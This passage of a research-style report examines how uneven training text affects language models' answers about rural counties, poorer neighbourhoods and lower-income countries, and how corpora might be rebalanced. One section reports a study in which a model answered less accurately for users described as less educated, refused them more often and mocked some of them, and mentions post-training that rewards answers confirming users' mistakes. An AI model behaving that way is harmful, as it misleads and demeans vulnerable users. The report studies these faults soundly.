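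Campanella and van der Goot tested five models on facts that a job-matching service might need. For each of 384 metropolitan areas, the models estimated the salaries of nurses, software engineers and warehouse workers, the staff sizes of large local employers, and the driving times between random points. The researchers compared the estimates with data from the job site Indeed, a list of employers and Google Maps. The table gives GPT-4's results, which had the lowest median error on all three tasks.

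| What GPT-4 estimated | Average error, ten largest areas | Average error, ten smallest areas | Correlation between error and population (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 13% | 23% | −0.41 |
| Employers' local staff | 69% | 244% | −0.32 |
| Driving times | 57% | 233% | −0.19 |

The correlation between population and error was negative for every model and task, meaning that errors tended to be larger in less populous areas, but in one case it was only −0.008, which is effectively zero. Even for GPT-4's salary estimates, population explained just 17% of the variation in error.

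The study's error measure probably exaggerates the gap for employers. A model with no information that guessed 500 staff every time would have an error of 400% for an employer with 100 staff and 95% for one with 10,000. Big cities have bigger employers, so this model would appear to have learned more about big cities. Salaries vary much less between areas, which makes the salary result the most convincing of the three.

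*Big City Bias* is now mainly of historical interest, because the models it tested date from 2023. It covers only metropolitan areas and doesn't compare rich areas with poor ones. The trend suggests that models would do worse on a nonmetro county than on Eagle Pass, but the study didn't test any nonmetro counties.

### Rural counties

The most relevant test for rural America is *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025), which has 14,782 questions about 526 counties. Some are about official figures, including farm statistics such as how much cropland farmers fertilize. Others draw on local news articles and Reddit forums for particular towns. About 54% of the questions concern nonmetro counties, counting the counties the paper calls suburban, which are outside metropolitan areas under the Department of Agriculture's codes.

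The 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, did badly. Without web search, the best score was 52.5% on the questions without numerical answers and 12.8% on the numerical ones. The numerical score was low partly because any answer more than 2% off counted as wrong. For example, a model that gave a county's median income as $51,500 when it was $50,000 would get no credit.

These scores combine rural and urban counties, so they can't show a rural disadvantage. Models also did poorly on urban counties. A third of the numerical questions were about urban counties, and the best model answered at most 38% of those correctly, a figure it would reach only if it got every other question wrong. Much of the problem may be that models recall figures poorly for any county.

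Web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the non-numerical questions from 52.5% to 56.8% but lowered GPT-4.1's from 47.0% to 35.6%. The 13.6-point gain that the paper highlights for Gemini seems to come from comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro using search with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. On numerical questions, search helped GPT-4.1 and made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gao and colleagues point out that search engines often fail to index county newsletters and local reports properly.

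No one appears to have published a comparison of how accurately late-2026 models answer questions about rural and urban counties, including questions about farming, clinics and other local services. Researchers could run one fairly cheaply with the *LocalBench* questions, but they would need to replace the older news questions or at least check that their answers are still correct.

### Restaurants in five cities

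The most detailed test with recent models is about restaurants. In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) sent nearly a million requests to five models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. In each request, they asked for ten restaurants near one of 304 neighbourhoods in Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. They made the requests for 320 invented users, who differed in age, sex, income and whether they lived nearby.

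On average, 31.1% of the restaurants that the models named did not match any real venue within five kilometres. The rate was lower for newer models, falling from 35.2% for GPT-4o mini to 24.3% for GPT-6 Luna, and from 31.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 23.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The share of false suggestions that a user sees may differ from three in ten, because the researchers counted each different name once. A restaurant that a model recommended to all 320 users counted the same as one it made up for a single user. The researchers also counted real restaurants on the other side of the city as invented, which could inflate the rate in outlying neighbourhoods if models tend to default to famous places downtown.

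Chen and colleagues then fitted a regression to see which neighbourhoods had the most invented restaurants. In a second experiment, they gave the models a list of 100 real venues near each neighbourhood and told them to choose ten. The table shows how the results changed when a neighbourhood characteristic rose by one standard deviation and the others stayed the same.

| Neighbourhood characteristic | Restaurants invented, in points | Listed venues never recommended, in points |
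|---|---|---|
| Visits to food venues | −9.8 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Residents with degrees | −5.3 | +0.9 |
| Reviews on the site Yelp | −2.9 | −1.6 |
| Population density | −1.3 | +1.9 |
| Median household income | +4.4 | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Residents who walk to work | +1.8 | +0.8 |

Models invented more restaurants where fewer residents had degrees, but also where incomes were higher. The researchers suggest that affluent neighbourhoods may have more small, exclusive places that locals know and hardly anyone writes about. Because income and education tend to rise together, their effects nearly cancel out. A neighbourhood one standard deviation above average on both would have a rate of invented restaurants only about one point lower than an average neighbourhood.

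The audit is therefore weak evidence that models know less about poor neighbourhoods as such, but much better evidence that they know less about places few people visit or review. Those places include some poor neighbourhoods and some wealthy residential ones.

### Missing knowledge and selective attention

Giving the models a list of 100 real venues supplied the knowledge they had lacked, so they almost entirely stopped inventing restaurants. But a given model still never recommended 41.5% of the listed venues to any of the 320 users. Chen and colleagues call this selective attention, because the model had the information in its prompt and repeatedly passed over the same venues.

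Leaving out a venue isn't an error in the way that inventing one is. A model that recommended the same ten excellent restaurants from a list of 100 to everyone who asked for ten would never recommend the other 90. It matters how the models choose, though, and they seem to favour restaurants that people talk about a lot over those that people like. A venue with one standard deviation more Yelp reviews had 39% higher odds of being recommended at least once, while a similar increase in its Yelp rating raised the odds by only 2%.

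All five models left out the same 18.8% of the venues, compared with an expected 2.0% if their omissions were independent. Someone who switched to a different chatbot would therefore often miss the same places. Some of these may be places that any sensible guide would skip, since the lists were random samples of everything that sells food.

The amount of text about a restaurant can't fully explain how often the models recommend it. McDonald's must be one of the most written-about restaurants in the world, but the models recommended it much less often than people visit it. In a simulation in which 10% of dining decisions followed the models' advice, the average McDonald's lost about $42,000 a year and the average independent restaurant gained about $14,000.

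The choices also depended on who was asking. Given the same lists, the models recommended venues to the richest users where a typical purchase cost more than twice as much as at the venues they recommended to the poorest. The users' budgets presumably differed, which could justify the gap, but a gap of about $13 per purchase remained when the researchers repeated the test with GPT-4o mini and gave every user the same budget.

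With the fixed lists, neighbourhood income made no clear difference to how many venues models overlooked, and they overlooked slightly more where more residents had degrees. This selective attention could still harm a good restaurant with few reviews, but that is a different problem from the one in the third premise.

Chen and colleagues compared GPT-6 Luna with and without web search, which lets a model look up what it did not learn in training. Search clearly reduced invention in only two of the five cities. The share of real venues that the model never named did not fall in any city, and it rose in three. The model also did badly on mostly the same neighbourhoods with and without search, with a correlation of 0.88 for invention.

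The study doesn't establish why, but one likely reason is that search engines draw on the same uneven web as the training corpus. A search for restaurants in a little-reviewed neighbourhood may return a few "best of the city" lists, which name places the corpus already covered. The list of 100 venues worked because it came from a database that included restaurants whether or not anyone had written about them.

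All five cities are large, and the researchers warn that smaller ones may differ. In a town with eight restaurants, for example, a model given a complete list would have little room to overlook any of them. Without the list, a model asked for ten could reach ten only by inventing restaurants or naming some from elsewhere.

### Differences between countries

The gaps between countries are wider and better documented. WorldBench (2024) tests models on World Bank statistics for each country. According to *BRoverbs* (2025), error rates were notably higher for lower-income countries, particularly in Sub-Saharan Africa. In *ListQA* (2026), a test whose answers are lists of facts from Wikipedia, scores were lowest for Africa and Asia across all the models tested.

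Earlier work connected such gaps to the training text. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, found a correlation of 0.82 between a country's GDP and how often its name appeared in the text used to train BERT. When they hid country names in Wikipedia sentences, BERT correctly filled in 42% of the frequently mentioned names and 26% of the rarely mentioned ones.

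Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023), in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, measured how likely models were to name each country after phrases like "I live in". They counted a country as erased if the model gave it a probability less than a third of its share of the world's English speakers. Nigeria, Pakistan, Uganda, Eswatini and Madagascar were erased in all ten models. In the model the team examined most closely, the predictions matched how often each country appeared in the training text much better than they matched its English-speaking population. This suggests that models reproduce an imbalance in the text, although a model can give a lot of accurate information about Uganda and still assign a low probability to a speaker living there.

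The most useful recent test is *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026), because it uses the same 100 questions for Nigeria, Britain and the United States. The questions cover official statistics, mostly on population and health, and come in English and four languages spoken in Nigeria. In English, eight models averaged 20% on Nigeria, 49% on Britain and 50% on the United States. Three strong models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, scored 66% to 79% on the two richer countries, but no model exceeded 31% on Nigeria in any language.

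Afolabi and colleagues argue that old training data can't explain the gap, because models did no better on Nigeria's 2006 census than on recent figures. But only three questions were about that census, and 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers came from one survey whose final report appeared in 2025. Some models may have finished training too early to learn much from it.

The gap also depends on the kind of fact. In a larger set of questions on all 54 African countries, Claude Opus 5 scored 96% on culture and 98% on politics but 26% on statistics. The culture and politics questions cover facts such as capitals, leaders and landmarks, which people everywhere write about. The statistics are also public, but mostly in tables in PDF reports. Afolabi and colleagues think models learn little from these tables because the training text is mainly prose. More writing by Nigerians may not help a model learn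 Nigeria's fertility rate unless some of it mentions the rate.

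## Effects on people who use deployed systems

The fourth premise is that these gaps harm people. The table gives an example of each of the three kinds of harm and the evidence that would show that it came from training text.

| Harm | Example | What would point to training text |
|---|---|---|
| Worse service | A chatbot names the wrong Saturday clinic for a remote county but the right one for Chicago | Adding text about the county corrects the answer |
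| Unequal decisions | Software rates two tenants with the same finances differently because only one has a degree | The tendency exists before post-training, and changing the text changes it |
| Misportrayal or loss of voice | A model turns a farmer's angry letter into corporate prose | A model trained on more writing by farmers, with the same post-training, keeps more of the letter's style |

### Who uses AI

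Bad answers mainly harm the people who use AI, and poorer and less educated Americans use it less than others. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found that 49% used chatbots. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) summarises a Census Bureau survey of whether anyone in the household had used AI in the past two months. The table also includes figures on work from the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) and county estimates from Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*.

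| Measure | Lowest group | Middle group | Highest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots, by income (February 2026) | 41% (lower) | 49% (middle) | 66% (upper) |
| Household used AI, by education (June 2025) | 30% (no high school diploma) | 56% (some college) | 75% (bachelor's degree) |
| Use AI at work to summarise, interpret or translate, by education (March 2026) | 16% (high school or less) | 25% (some college) | 46% (bachelor's degree) |
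| Working-age people using AI, by type of county (2026) | 16% (rural) | 22% (small urban centres) | 33% (metropolitan) |

Income seems to matter more for whether people use AI than for what they do with it. Ford and Ford (2026) analysed the June 2025 survey in *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?* and found that use rose strongly with both income and education. Among people who used AI, those with more education used it for more purposes, but income made little difference.

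The rural gap is less certain. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies*, explain that Microsoft's estimates come mostly from desktop and laptop computers, with an adjustment for phones. For small rural counties with little data, a statistical model fills in the estimate using data on neighbouring counties, residents' ages and county type. The figures also don't separate the effect of living in a rural area from the effect of age, and Pew found that only 23% of people aged 65 and over used chatbots.

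*Artificial Intelligence as a Health Communication Infrastructure for Metro and Nonmetro Residents* (Athiyaman, 2026) analysed survey answers from 1,343 adults. The Illinois Institute for Rural Affairs, which published the results, however, reports little or no link between AI use and living in a metro or nonmetro area. If a fifth of the sample was rural, the margin of error for that group would be about six points, so a gap as large as the one Microsoft found should have shown up. But Microsoft's rural category includes only counties with almost no urban population, and the survey's nonmetro group was probably broader.

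People who use AI less get fewer wrong answers from it, but they also miss whatever help it offers. Poor service could be one reason for low use. In Axios' *AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines* (2026), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, conceded that companies still have to make products useful and easy to use. But about six in ten Americans who don't use chatbots told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason, a larger share than cited concerns about accuracy.

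### Worse service

People of different classes use chatbots for different things. Bassignana and colleagues asked 1,000 American and British adults to place themselves on a ten-step social ladder, and counted steps 1 to 3 as lower status and 8 to 10 as upper. People of higher status used chatbots more often, and more for work, coding and editing. People of lower status used them more for general knowledge, brainstorming and casual conversation.

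The 6,482 prompts also differed in wording. Lower-status participants wrote 27.0 words per prompt on average, compared with 22.3 in the middle group and 18.4 in the upper group. Their words were also slightly more concrete, scoring 2.66 on a scale from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), compared with 2.57 for the upper group. According to the paper's abstract, lower-status users wrote "hello" and "thank you" more often, but that difference was not statistically significant.

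Some of the clearest differences were in what people needed. In prompts about money, a lower-status participant asked how to reduce debt, while an upper-status one asked how long to invest for. A model that was excellent at investment questions but bad at debt questions could serve the poorer user worse even if it treated everyone the same. Developers might not notice, because standard benchmarks test editing and mathematics more easily than the open-ended questions that lower-status users asked more often.

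The survey did not measure the quality of the answers. Ford and Ford interpret the shorter, more abstract prompts as a sign that higher-status users get more out of AI, but a longer prompt may give a model useful details. Researchers could test the effect of style separately from that of topic by asking the same question in each group's usual style and having people grade the answers without seeing the prompts.

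The best-known experiment on whether language models give some users worse answers than others tested models that are now more than two years old. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the person asking. The biographies varied in education, command of English and country of origin. There were 817 questions on common misconceptions and 1,000 on school science.

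All three models were significantly less accurate on questions about misconceptions for users whose biographies showed less education than for users with no biography. On science questions, the drop was clear only for Claude. Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. In one refusal, the stated reason was that the question seemed to be outside the user's experience of life in a small village.

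Missing facts can't explain this fault in service, because the questions were identical and Claude answered some of them correctly for other users. Training text could still have contributed. A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, and a mistaken answer may be more likely to follow a biography of someone with little schooling. Poole-Dayan and colleagues think that biases in the training data and post-training both played a part. In post-training, for example, people who rate answers may reward ones that confirm their own mistakes, which could train a model to give answers that match what a user seems likely to believe. The experiment included no models without post-training, so it can't separate these causes.

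The biographies may also have exaggerated the effect. A language model wrote most of them, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that some were caricatures. Few people give a biography before asking a science question, though chatbots that remember earlier conversations may learn similar details.

Newer tests don't show a consistent disadvantage:

- *The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested three models on emotional reasoning and found no significant difference between users who had dropped out of high school and users with degrees, or between income groups. But it used only ten base profiles for this comparison, so it could easily have missed a modest gap.
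- *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) asked two models to predict the side effects of drugs. GPT-4o was less accurate for highly educated users. A medical version of Llama did worse for people with postgraduate degrees or private insurance, and better for people with less education or unstable housing.
- *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) asked four models to explain mathematics and science problems to students in India and the United States. All four gave more complex explanations to students with high incomes.

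The last result is the most relevant to social class, but the effect can be small. On questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, GPT-4o-mini's explanations were at a grade level of 11.11 for high-income Indian students and 10.68 for low-income ones. A simpler explanation may also be better. The difference would be harmful if poorer students learned less from their version, or if it left out steps they needed for the exam, so a test of harm would need to measure what students learned.

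These experiments all held the question constant and changed the description of the user. They don't test for worse answers caused by missing text, which is a much more plausible explanation when models invent restaurants in neighbourhoods with few reviews. In such cases, a model could give every user the same wrong answer and mainly harm the people who live nearby.

### Unequal decisions

AI can affect people who don't use it, because a hospital, lender or landlord may use it to make decisions about them. *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) tested how three models handled a medical case when only the patient's circumstances changed. The patient had a constant headache that had lasted two weeks, with blurred vision and nausea. These symptoms can indicate dangerous pressure inside the skull and need urgent attention whoever has them. The models had to choose between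 the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care.

In the main test, only a ZIP code indicated the patient's circumstances. Wong chose a rich and a poor ZIP code in each of six metropolitan areas, such as the Upper East Side and the South Bronx in New York. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 150 times for each ZIP code and sent 75.1% of patients from the poor areas to the emergency room, compared with 63.7% from the rich ones. The rate was higher for the poor ZIP code in all six pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini showed no reliable effect.

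However, those two results don't show that ZIP codes have no effect on Claude and GPT, because both models almost certainly sent nearly everyone to the emergency room, which left little room to send poor patients more often. Claude's gap was 0.1 points, with a p-value of 0.31. In samples of this size, a gap that small would normally have a p-value close to 1. A value of 0.31 is possible only if nearly all the answers were the same. The same calculation puts GPT-5.4-mini's overall emergency rate at about 98%. Those answers are sensible for these symptoms, but a less clear-cut case would be a better test.

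When the prompt stated the patient's circumstances outright, Claude's advice did change. It recommended the emergency room to every uninsured patient but to only 63% of those with private insurance through a job in finance. Gemini's rate ranged from 23% for someone in one of the "nicer postcodes" to 73% for someone in public housing. Each figure comes from only 30 answers, but the differences are large.

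Wong describes the direction of the difference as protective, since poorer patients got the more cautious advice. There is a reasonable medical case for such a difference. An American without insurance or a regular doctor may be unable to get an appointment next week, whereas an emergency department must treat people regardless of whether they can pay. If Gemini's answers had given this reason, the patient could have corrected a false assumption, but none of its answers to the ZIP code prompts mentioned income, cost or location. When the prompts stated the patient's circumstances, Gemini changed its advice even though it rated the symptoms about equally severe for everyone.

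If everyone with these symptoms needs urgent care, Gemini gave the wrong advice to about 25% of patients from poor areas and 36% from rich ones, so it failed the rich patients more often. If Gemini also recommends urgent care more often to poorer patients with minor complaints, it might send them to the emergency room unnecessarily, which could mean a large bill and a day without pay. Wong tested only one set of symptoms, so the size of that risk is unknown.

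A learned association with poverty is a different problem from missing text. Gemini could treat Fairhill differently from Rittenhouse Square, both in Philadelphia, only because it had learned something about the people who live there, which could be their income or something that often goes with it, such as race. With no training text about either area, it would have had no basis for distinguishing between them. Adding more text by Fairhill's residents might weaken the association if it showed how varied their lives are, or strengthen it if many of them wrote about struggling to see a doctor. Telling Gemini to ignore where patients live roughly halved its gap, to 5.8 points, without any change to the training text.

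Models seem to make similar guesses in other advice. In *Where Should I Study?* (2025), a Mistral model recommended universities to students described as high or low class. Its recommendations had a 41% lower reputation score for the low-class students. Some students with little money would welcome an affordable college nearby. Others would get a scholarship to a famous one but may never apply if the model doesn't mention it.

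Ratings of applicants fit the missing-text explanation even less well. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) examined ratings of credit, hiring and rental applications, with stated finances or occupation held constant. Across eight groups defined by gender, race and education, white men without degrees received the lowest average ratings in all three settings. When each trait was considered separately, the ratings favoured degree holders, women and Black applicants. The preference for degrees fits the argument about class. But if groups got low ratings because they wrote little of the corpus, we would expect the opposite result for gender and race, since men are heavily overrepresented among the people who chose GPT-2's web pages, and text in African American Language is scarce. The paper does not establish the cause.

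Differences between developers also suggest that later training matters. For *SocioEval*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to choose between people of two social classes in 240 questions. One question was which person to hire for a job with clients, based on first impressions of their clothes. Annotators judged 0.42% of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to be biased, compared with 33.75% for a small Mistral model. Developers train on much the same public web text, so differences in their corpora seem unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

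Anthropic's models refused more than 80% of the questions, and the annotators counted refusals as unbiased. Claude's low score therefore shows that it rarely stated a preference, but it may still have learned associations. Wong's result for uninsured patients suggests that a person's circumstances can still affect a Claude model's answers when the question is medical and doesn't ask it to compare social classes.

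All of this evidence on decisions comes from invented cases. In practice, a hospital might have a nurse check the model's advice, and a lender might use the model only to summarise documents. Staff could correct an unequal recommendation or follow it without noticing. Studies of what happened to real patients and applicants, including whether staff overruled the model, would make the harm easier to judge.

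### Misportrayal and loss of voice

Some misportrayal is mockery. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals in their experiment and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, but in less than 1% of those to highly educated users. Some imitated dialect, including one that began "Well shucks". A model could learn such caricatures from novels and scripts that outsiders wrote about rural people. More writing by rural people might give it better examples. However, a model can learn how people really write and still produce a caricature, so post-training could be the more direct remedy.

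Loss of voice is less obvious because it often comes with help that people asked for. Having a model rewrite a letter may move it closer to the model's usual style, which resembled that of more advantaged applicants in the study of college essays. Liang and colleagues estimated how common such help has become in 687,241 complaints to the US consumer finance regulator. The share of text that a model had written or substantially changed rose from a false-positive level of 1.5% before ChatGPT to 15.3% by August 2023, then levelled off at about 18% a year later.

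Such text was more common in highly urban areas, but also in areas with fewer graduates. Urban living doesn't explain the education result, because within highly urban areas the share was 21.4% where fewer people had degrees and 17.8% where more did. Rurality doesn't fully explain the differences between states either. Arkansas had the highest share, at 29.2%, and West Virginia the lowest, at 2.6%, although both are relatively poor and rural. The data end in 2024, and newer models may write text that is harder to detect.

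The education result is surprising, since people with less education use AI less overall. Area figures can't show which residents used the models, but people who find writing hard have the most to gain from help with tasks like a formal complaint. A person with a strong case against a debt collector may not know how to put the dates in order or which details matter, and a model can help with both. Liang and colleagues suggest that the tools may help equalise consumer advocacy, though they didn't measure whether assisted complaints got better results.

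Harm to language could come later, if public text written with a model's help becomes training data. Suppose a model was trained on little writing by rural people and turns their letters into standard prose. If they publish the rewritten letters, the next corpus will contain less of their own language, and the next model may rewrite their letters even more heavily. Liang and colleagues didn't study this loop, and nobody knows how strong it is.

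A quality filter could speed up the loop in which model-written text becomes training data. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 rural complaints, a model would have written 109, based on the 10.9% estimate for less urban areas. If a filter that favors polished prose kept 20% of those and 10% of the others, about 22 and 89 would remain, and the model-written share would rise from 11% to 20%. A developer that removed machine-written text would slow the loop, but could also remove the only public account of someone's problem with a bank.

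If rural people use models less than others, their share of the remaining human-written text goes up, and so does their representation ratio. In the invented country where rural residents wrote 8% of the tokens, applying the complaint rates for less urban and highly urban areas (10.9% and 18.2%) would raise their share of the human-written text to about 8.7%, and their ratio from 0.4 to 0.43. The amount of human-written text would still fall for everyone. Models might also help people publish things they would otherwise never have written, which would add their experiences to the corpus, but in a model's words.

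Someone writing to a bank about a foreclosure notice may well accept a model's changes to their regional grammar, because they probably care more about getting a reply. The same person might feel differently about a eulogy or a letter to the town paper, where sounding like themselves is much of the purpose. A model that corrected the spelling and left the rest alone would suit both kinds of writing, but it would have to distinguish mistakes from regional usage.

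## Whether and how to make training text more representative

If missing text causes harm, developers have a reason to act, but not necessarily by changing the corpus. They would first need to know what the new corpus should look like and whether a cheaper fix would do as much good. People who want more representative text disagree about what it should represent, so they can also disagree about whether a given corpus has a problem at all.

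### What the text should match

One possible target is a representation ratio of 1. In the invented country, a developer would meet it by raising the rural share of tokens from 8% to 20%. This target counts everyone, including people who never use AI but whose landlord or hospital does. But a model learns from the amount of text, not the ratio, so small places like Eagle Pass would still be at a disadvantage.

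A company might prefer to match its training text to its users. Suppose that 16% of the country's online adults are rural and they are half as likely as other adults to use a chatbot, roughly the gap in Microsoft's county estimates. Rural people would then be 8.7% of users, and a corpus with 8% rural text would already nearly match. But if rural people stay away partly because the answers are poor, the company would be using their absence as a reason not to change the text.

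Other people care about how well a model answers, not about each group's share of the training text. They think a developer should test whether questions in Appalachian English, or about a remote county, get answers as good as anyone else's, and then fix whatever fails. The right share of rural text would be whatever achieves this, which could be 3% or 40%. This approach comes closest to what matters to users, but somebody has to define "as good", few of the necessary tests exist, and a developer could close a gap by making the better answers worse.

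The most radical proposal is to stop building one corpus for everything. Gururangan and colleagues include this among their suggestions, arguing that the best training text may depend on what the model is for. At a minimum, they want developers to document why they chose each source, even if the reason is only that it was available. But with separate corpora, small communities don't have enough text to train a good model, and they lose the benefit of what a general model learns from other text. People also ask the same chatbot all kinds of questions, so its developer can't know in advance which specialised corpus they need.

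Changing a model's training text may also change how it writes, and people may not want that. Someone who types "might could" in a question about a lease may prefer a reply in standard English, and a reply in dialect could come across as mockery. This person needs the model to understand the question. Developers can adjust answer style separately in post-training, so the objection is stronger against having the model imitate users' writing than against adding their text to the training data.

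Some communities may not want developers to collect more of their writing. Ziems and colleagues point out that many people whose writing is in web corpora never agreed to its inclusion and don't know about it. Hirmer and colleagues warn that collecting language in poor rural areas can repeat colonial relationships, in which outsiders take the data and the community neither owns it nor benefits from it. Gururangan and colleagues, citing privacy concerns, did not train any model on their school articles, the sort of text a developer might want to add. If a community refuses, its low ratio is a choice, and developers shouldn't try to raise it. But residents may disagree, and a newspaper's owner could refuse on behalf of people who would like chatbots to have information about their town.

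### Repeating the text that exists

The quickest way to raise a group's share is *reweighting*, which means showing the model the group's text more often. If the group has a share *s* of the tokens and the developer wants a share *t*, the group's text needs this weight relative to everything else:

**weight = t × (1 − s) ÷ (s × (1 − t))**

Raising a group's share of the training text from 2% to 20% takes a weight of 0.20 × 0.98 ÷ (0.02 × 0.80), or about 12. The weight is more than ten because repeating the group's text also makes the corpus larger. For every 100 original tokens, the group's 2 become 24.5 and the other 98 stay, so the group has 24.5 of 122.5 tokens, or 20%. If a longer training run is too expensive, the developer can instead train the model on the group's text ten times and skip 18% of everyone else's.

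| Group's share now (target: 20%) | Weight, keeping all other text | Passes in a run of fixed length |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (invented rural group) | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 4.4% (same group after a filter like GPT-3's) | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| 2% | 12.3 | 10 |
| 0.5% | 49.8 | 40 |

Repeated text is worth less than new text. For years the usual guide to how many times to repeat it was a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that in that study up to about four passes over the same text did almost no harm, worthwhile gains continued to about 16 passes, and gains ended at 40. Chai and Xiong found in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) that tokens in a second pass were worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh ones. When they trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens, the best number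 of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion.

A weight of 12 may be more reasonable than those experiments suggest, because they repeated the whole corpus and reweighting repeats only a small part of it. Sedova and colleagues tested partial repetition in more than 2,000 training runs, many of which mixed a limited amount of German with plentiful English. The models could use the scarce text 15 to 20 times before it stopped helping, apparently because the fresh English kept them from overfitting, or memorising their training text and getting worse at predicting anything else. French, Swahili and mathematical text gave similar results.

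The same experiments give a reason not to fix a language's share of the training text in advance. With 50 million tokens of German available, the best share of German was 9.5% for a model with 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one with 539 million. The larger model trained on more text in total, so both shares amount to about 20 passes over the German text. Raising German to 20% of the larger model's training text would have required more than 200 passes.

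So raising a group's share of the training text from 2% to 20% may be feasible, but raising it from 0.5% to 20% probably isn't. Even the first is uncertain for a current commercial model, because Sedova and colleagues' largest model had only 805 million parameters, and larger models overfitted sooner. Developers who build bigger models also have no more rural writing to train them on.

Reweighting also amplifies labelling errors. If half the text labelled rural came from city writers, raising that text to 20% of the corpus would give rural writers only 10%. Within the rural text, reweighting would count a banker who blogs twelve times but still leave out neighbours who wrote nothing. Chai and Xiong found that more predictable text loses value faster when repeated, so census figures in a template would probably lose value faster than a good local column. If a model memorises what it sees often,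 heavy repetition could also make it more likely to reproduce residents' own words.

### Letting more text through the filter

Developers could loosen a filter before repeating the text that passes it. Sedova and colleagues compared different cutoffs for the classifier used to filter the DCLM corpus. The top 1% of documents contained 26 million tokens, which the model soon had to repeat heavily. After 30 billion tokens of training, the best model that used the top 10% had a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1%, so its perplexity was more than a third lower. The researchers measured loss on the classifier's own examples of good text, so the wider selection did better even by the filter's own standard. But they didn't check whether the extra documents came from different communities.

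A developer could also add letters to the editor, club newsletters, forum posts and transcribed speech to the reference corpus of good text. A classifier like GPT-3's should then penalise the word "I" less heavily. However, more junk may get through, since plenty of spam is also chatty, and the choice of new examples will still favour some ways of writing over others. The Olmo team's method of ranking documents within each topic avoids part of the problem, because a gardening column is ranked against other gardening pages rather than election coverage.

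A filter can't recover text that people never published. If a filter had cut the invented rural group from 8% of the text to 4.4%, replacing it with a perfectly even one would restore the group's share to 8% and its ratio to 0.4. Raising the ratio to 1 would still require giving the group's text a weight of 2.9, which the repetition research suggests is quite safe.

### Balancing by country

Researchers have already built corpora that match populations, but only by country. In *Geographically-Balanced Gigaword Corpora for 50 Language Varieties*, Dunn and Adams (2020) used population figures to decide how much web text to take from each country where people speak a language. Indian English and Algerian French therefore appear in proportion to their number of speakers. Their companion paper, *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora*, shows how large the adjustments can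 be.

| Region | Share of people | Share of web words | Web ratio | Twitter ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Asia | 23.3% | 2.7% | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 10.1% | 2.6% | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| North America | 4.8% | 1.4% | 0.29 | 1.77 |
| Eastern Europe | 2.4% | 27.4% | 11.4 | 3.3 |

The North American figure shows a risk of reweighting by such ratios. North Americans surely write more than their share of the web, but they appear underrepresented because the researchers located pages by country domain and left out .com. A developer who relied on the web ratio would multiply American and Canadian text by more than three.

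Weighting population by wealth doesn't make it a better predictor of how much web text comes from each country either. The correlation between population and the amount of web text was 0.39. Adjusting population for internet use raised the correlation to 0.49, but adjusting it for GDP per person lowered the correlation to 0.28.

Balancing the corpus without repeating text would also mean discarding most of the data. The web collection had 16.65 billion words, about 450 million of them from South Asia. If South Asian text had to make up 23.3% of the corpus, the corpus could have only 1.9 billion words, and the developer would discard 88% of the collection.

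Balancing training text by country would do little to represent poorer or rural people within each country. If the Indian text comes mostly from graduates in Bangalore and Delhi, increasing India's share would mostly add more text from the same group. Text could in principle also be balanced by American county, but this would require reliable county labels, which would reduce writers' privacy.

### Collecting new text

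Paying people to write or talk is the only one of these methods that can reach those who publish nothing, but it can't raise a group's share of the training text by much. Raising a group's share of Olmo's 5.9 trillion tokens from 2% to 20% only by adding text would take another 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 110 million hours of conversation if each hour yields 12,000 tokens.

A useful amount may be much smaller. Sedova and colleagues' smallest German set has 50 million tokens, which would take about 4,200 hours of speech, or two hours each from 2,100 people. In their experiments, that was enough to train a small model when it went through the text about 20 times. Nobody seems to have tested whether it would make a noticeable difference in a corpus of trillions of tokens, where even 20 passes would make up about 0.02% of the text. It might do more good in post-training, or as a test of whether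 models understand how people in a region talk.

The quality of such a collection depends on who runs it. Hirmer and colleagues recommend consulting local people beforehand, choosing participants at random, and making sure that powerful members of a group don't dominate the discussion. Collectors are always tempted to work where it is easiest. In Uganda, for example, older refugee settlements may be easier to work in than new ones, but the people there live differently. Hirmer and colleagues also want the community to own the data, which is still uncommon, though Indigenous data movements have set a precedent. Ownership would let a community charge developers for the recordings, limit how they use them, or refuse them access.

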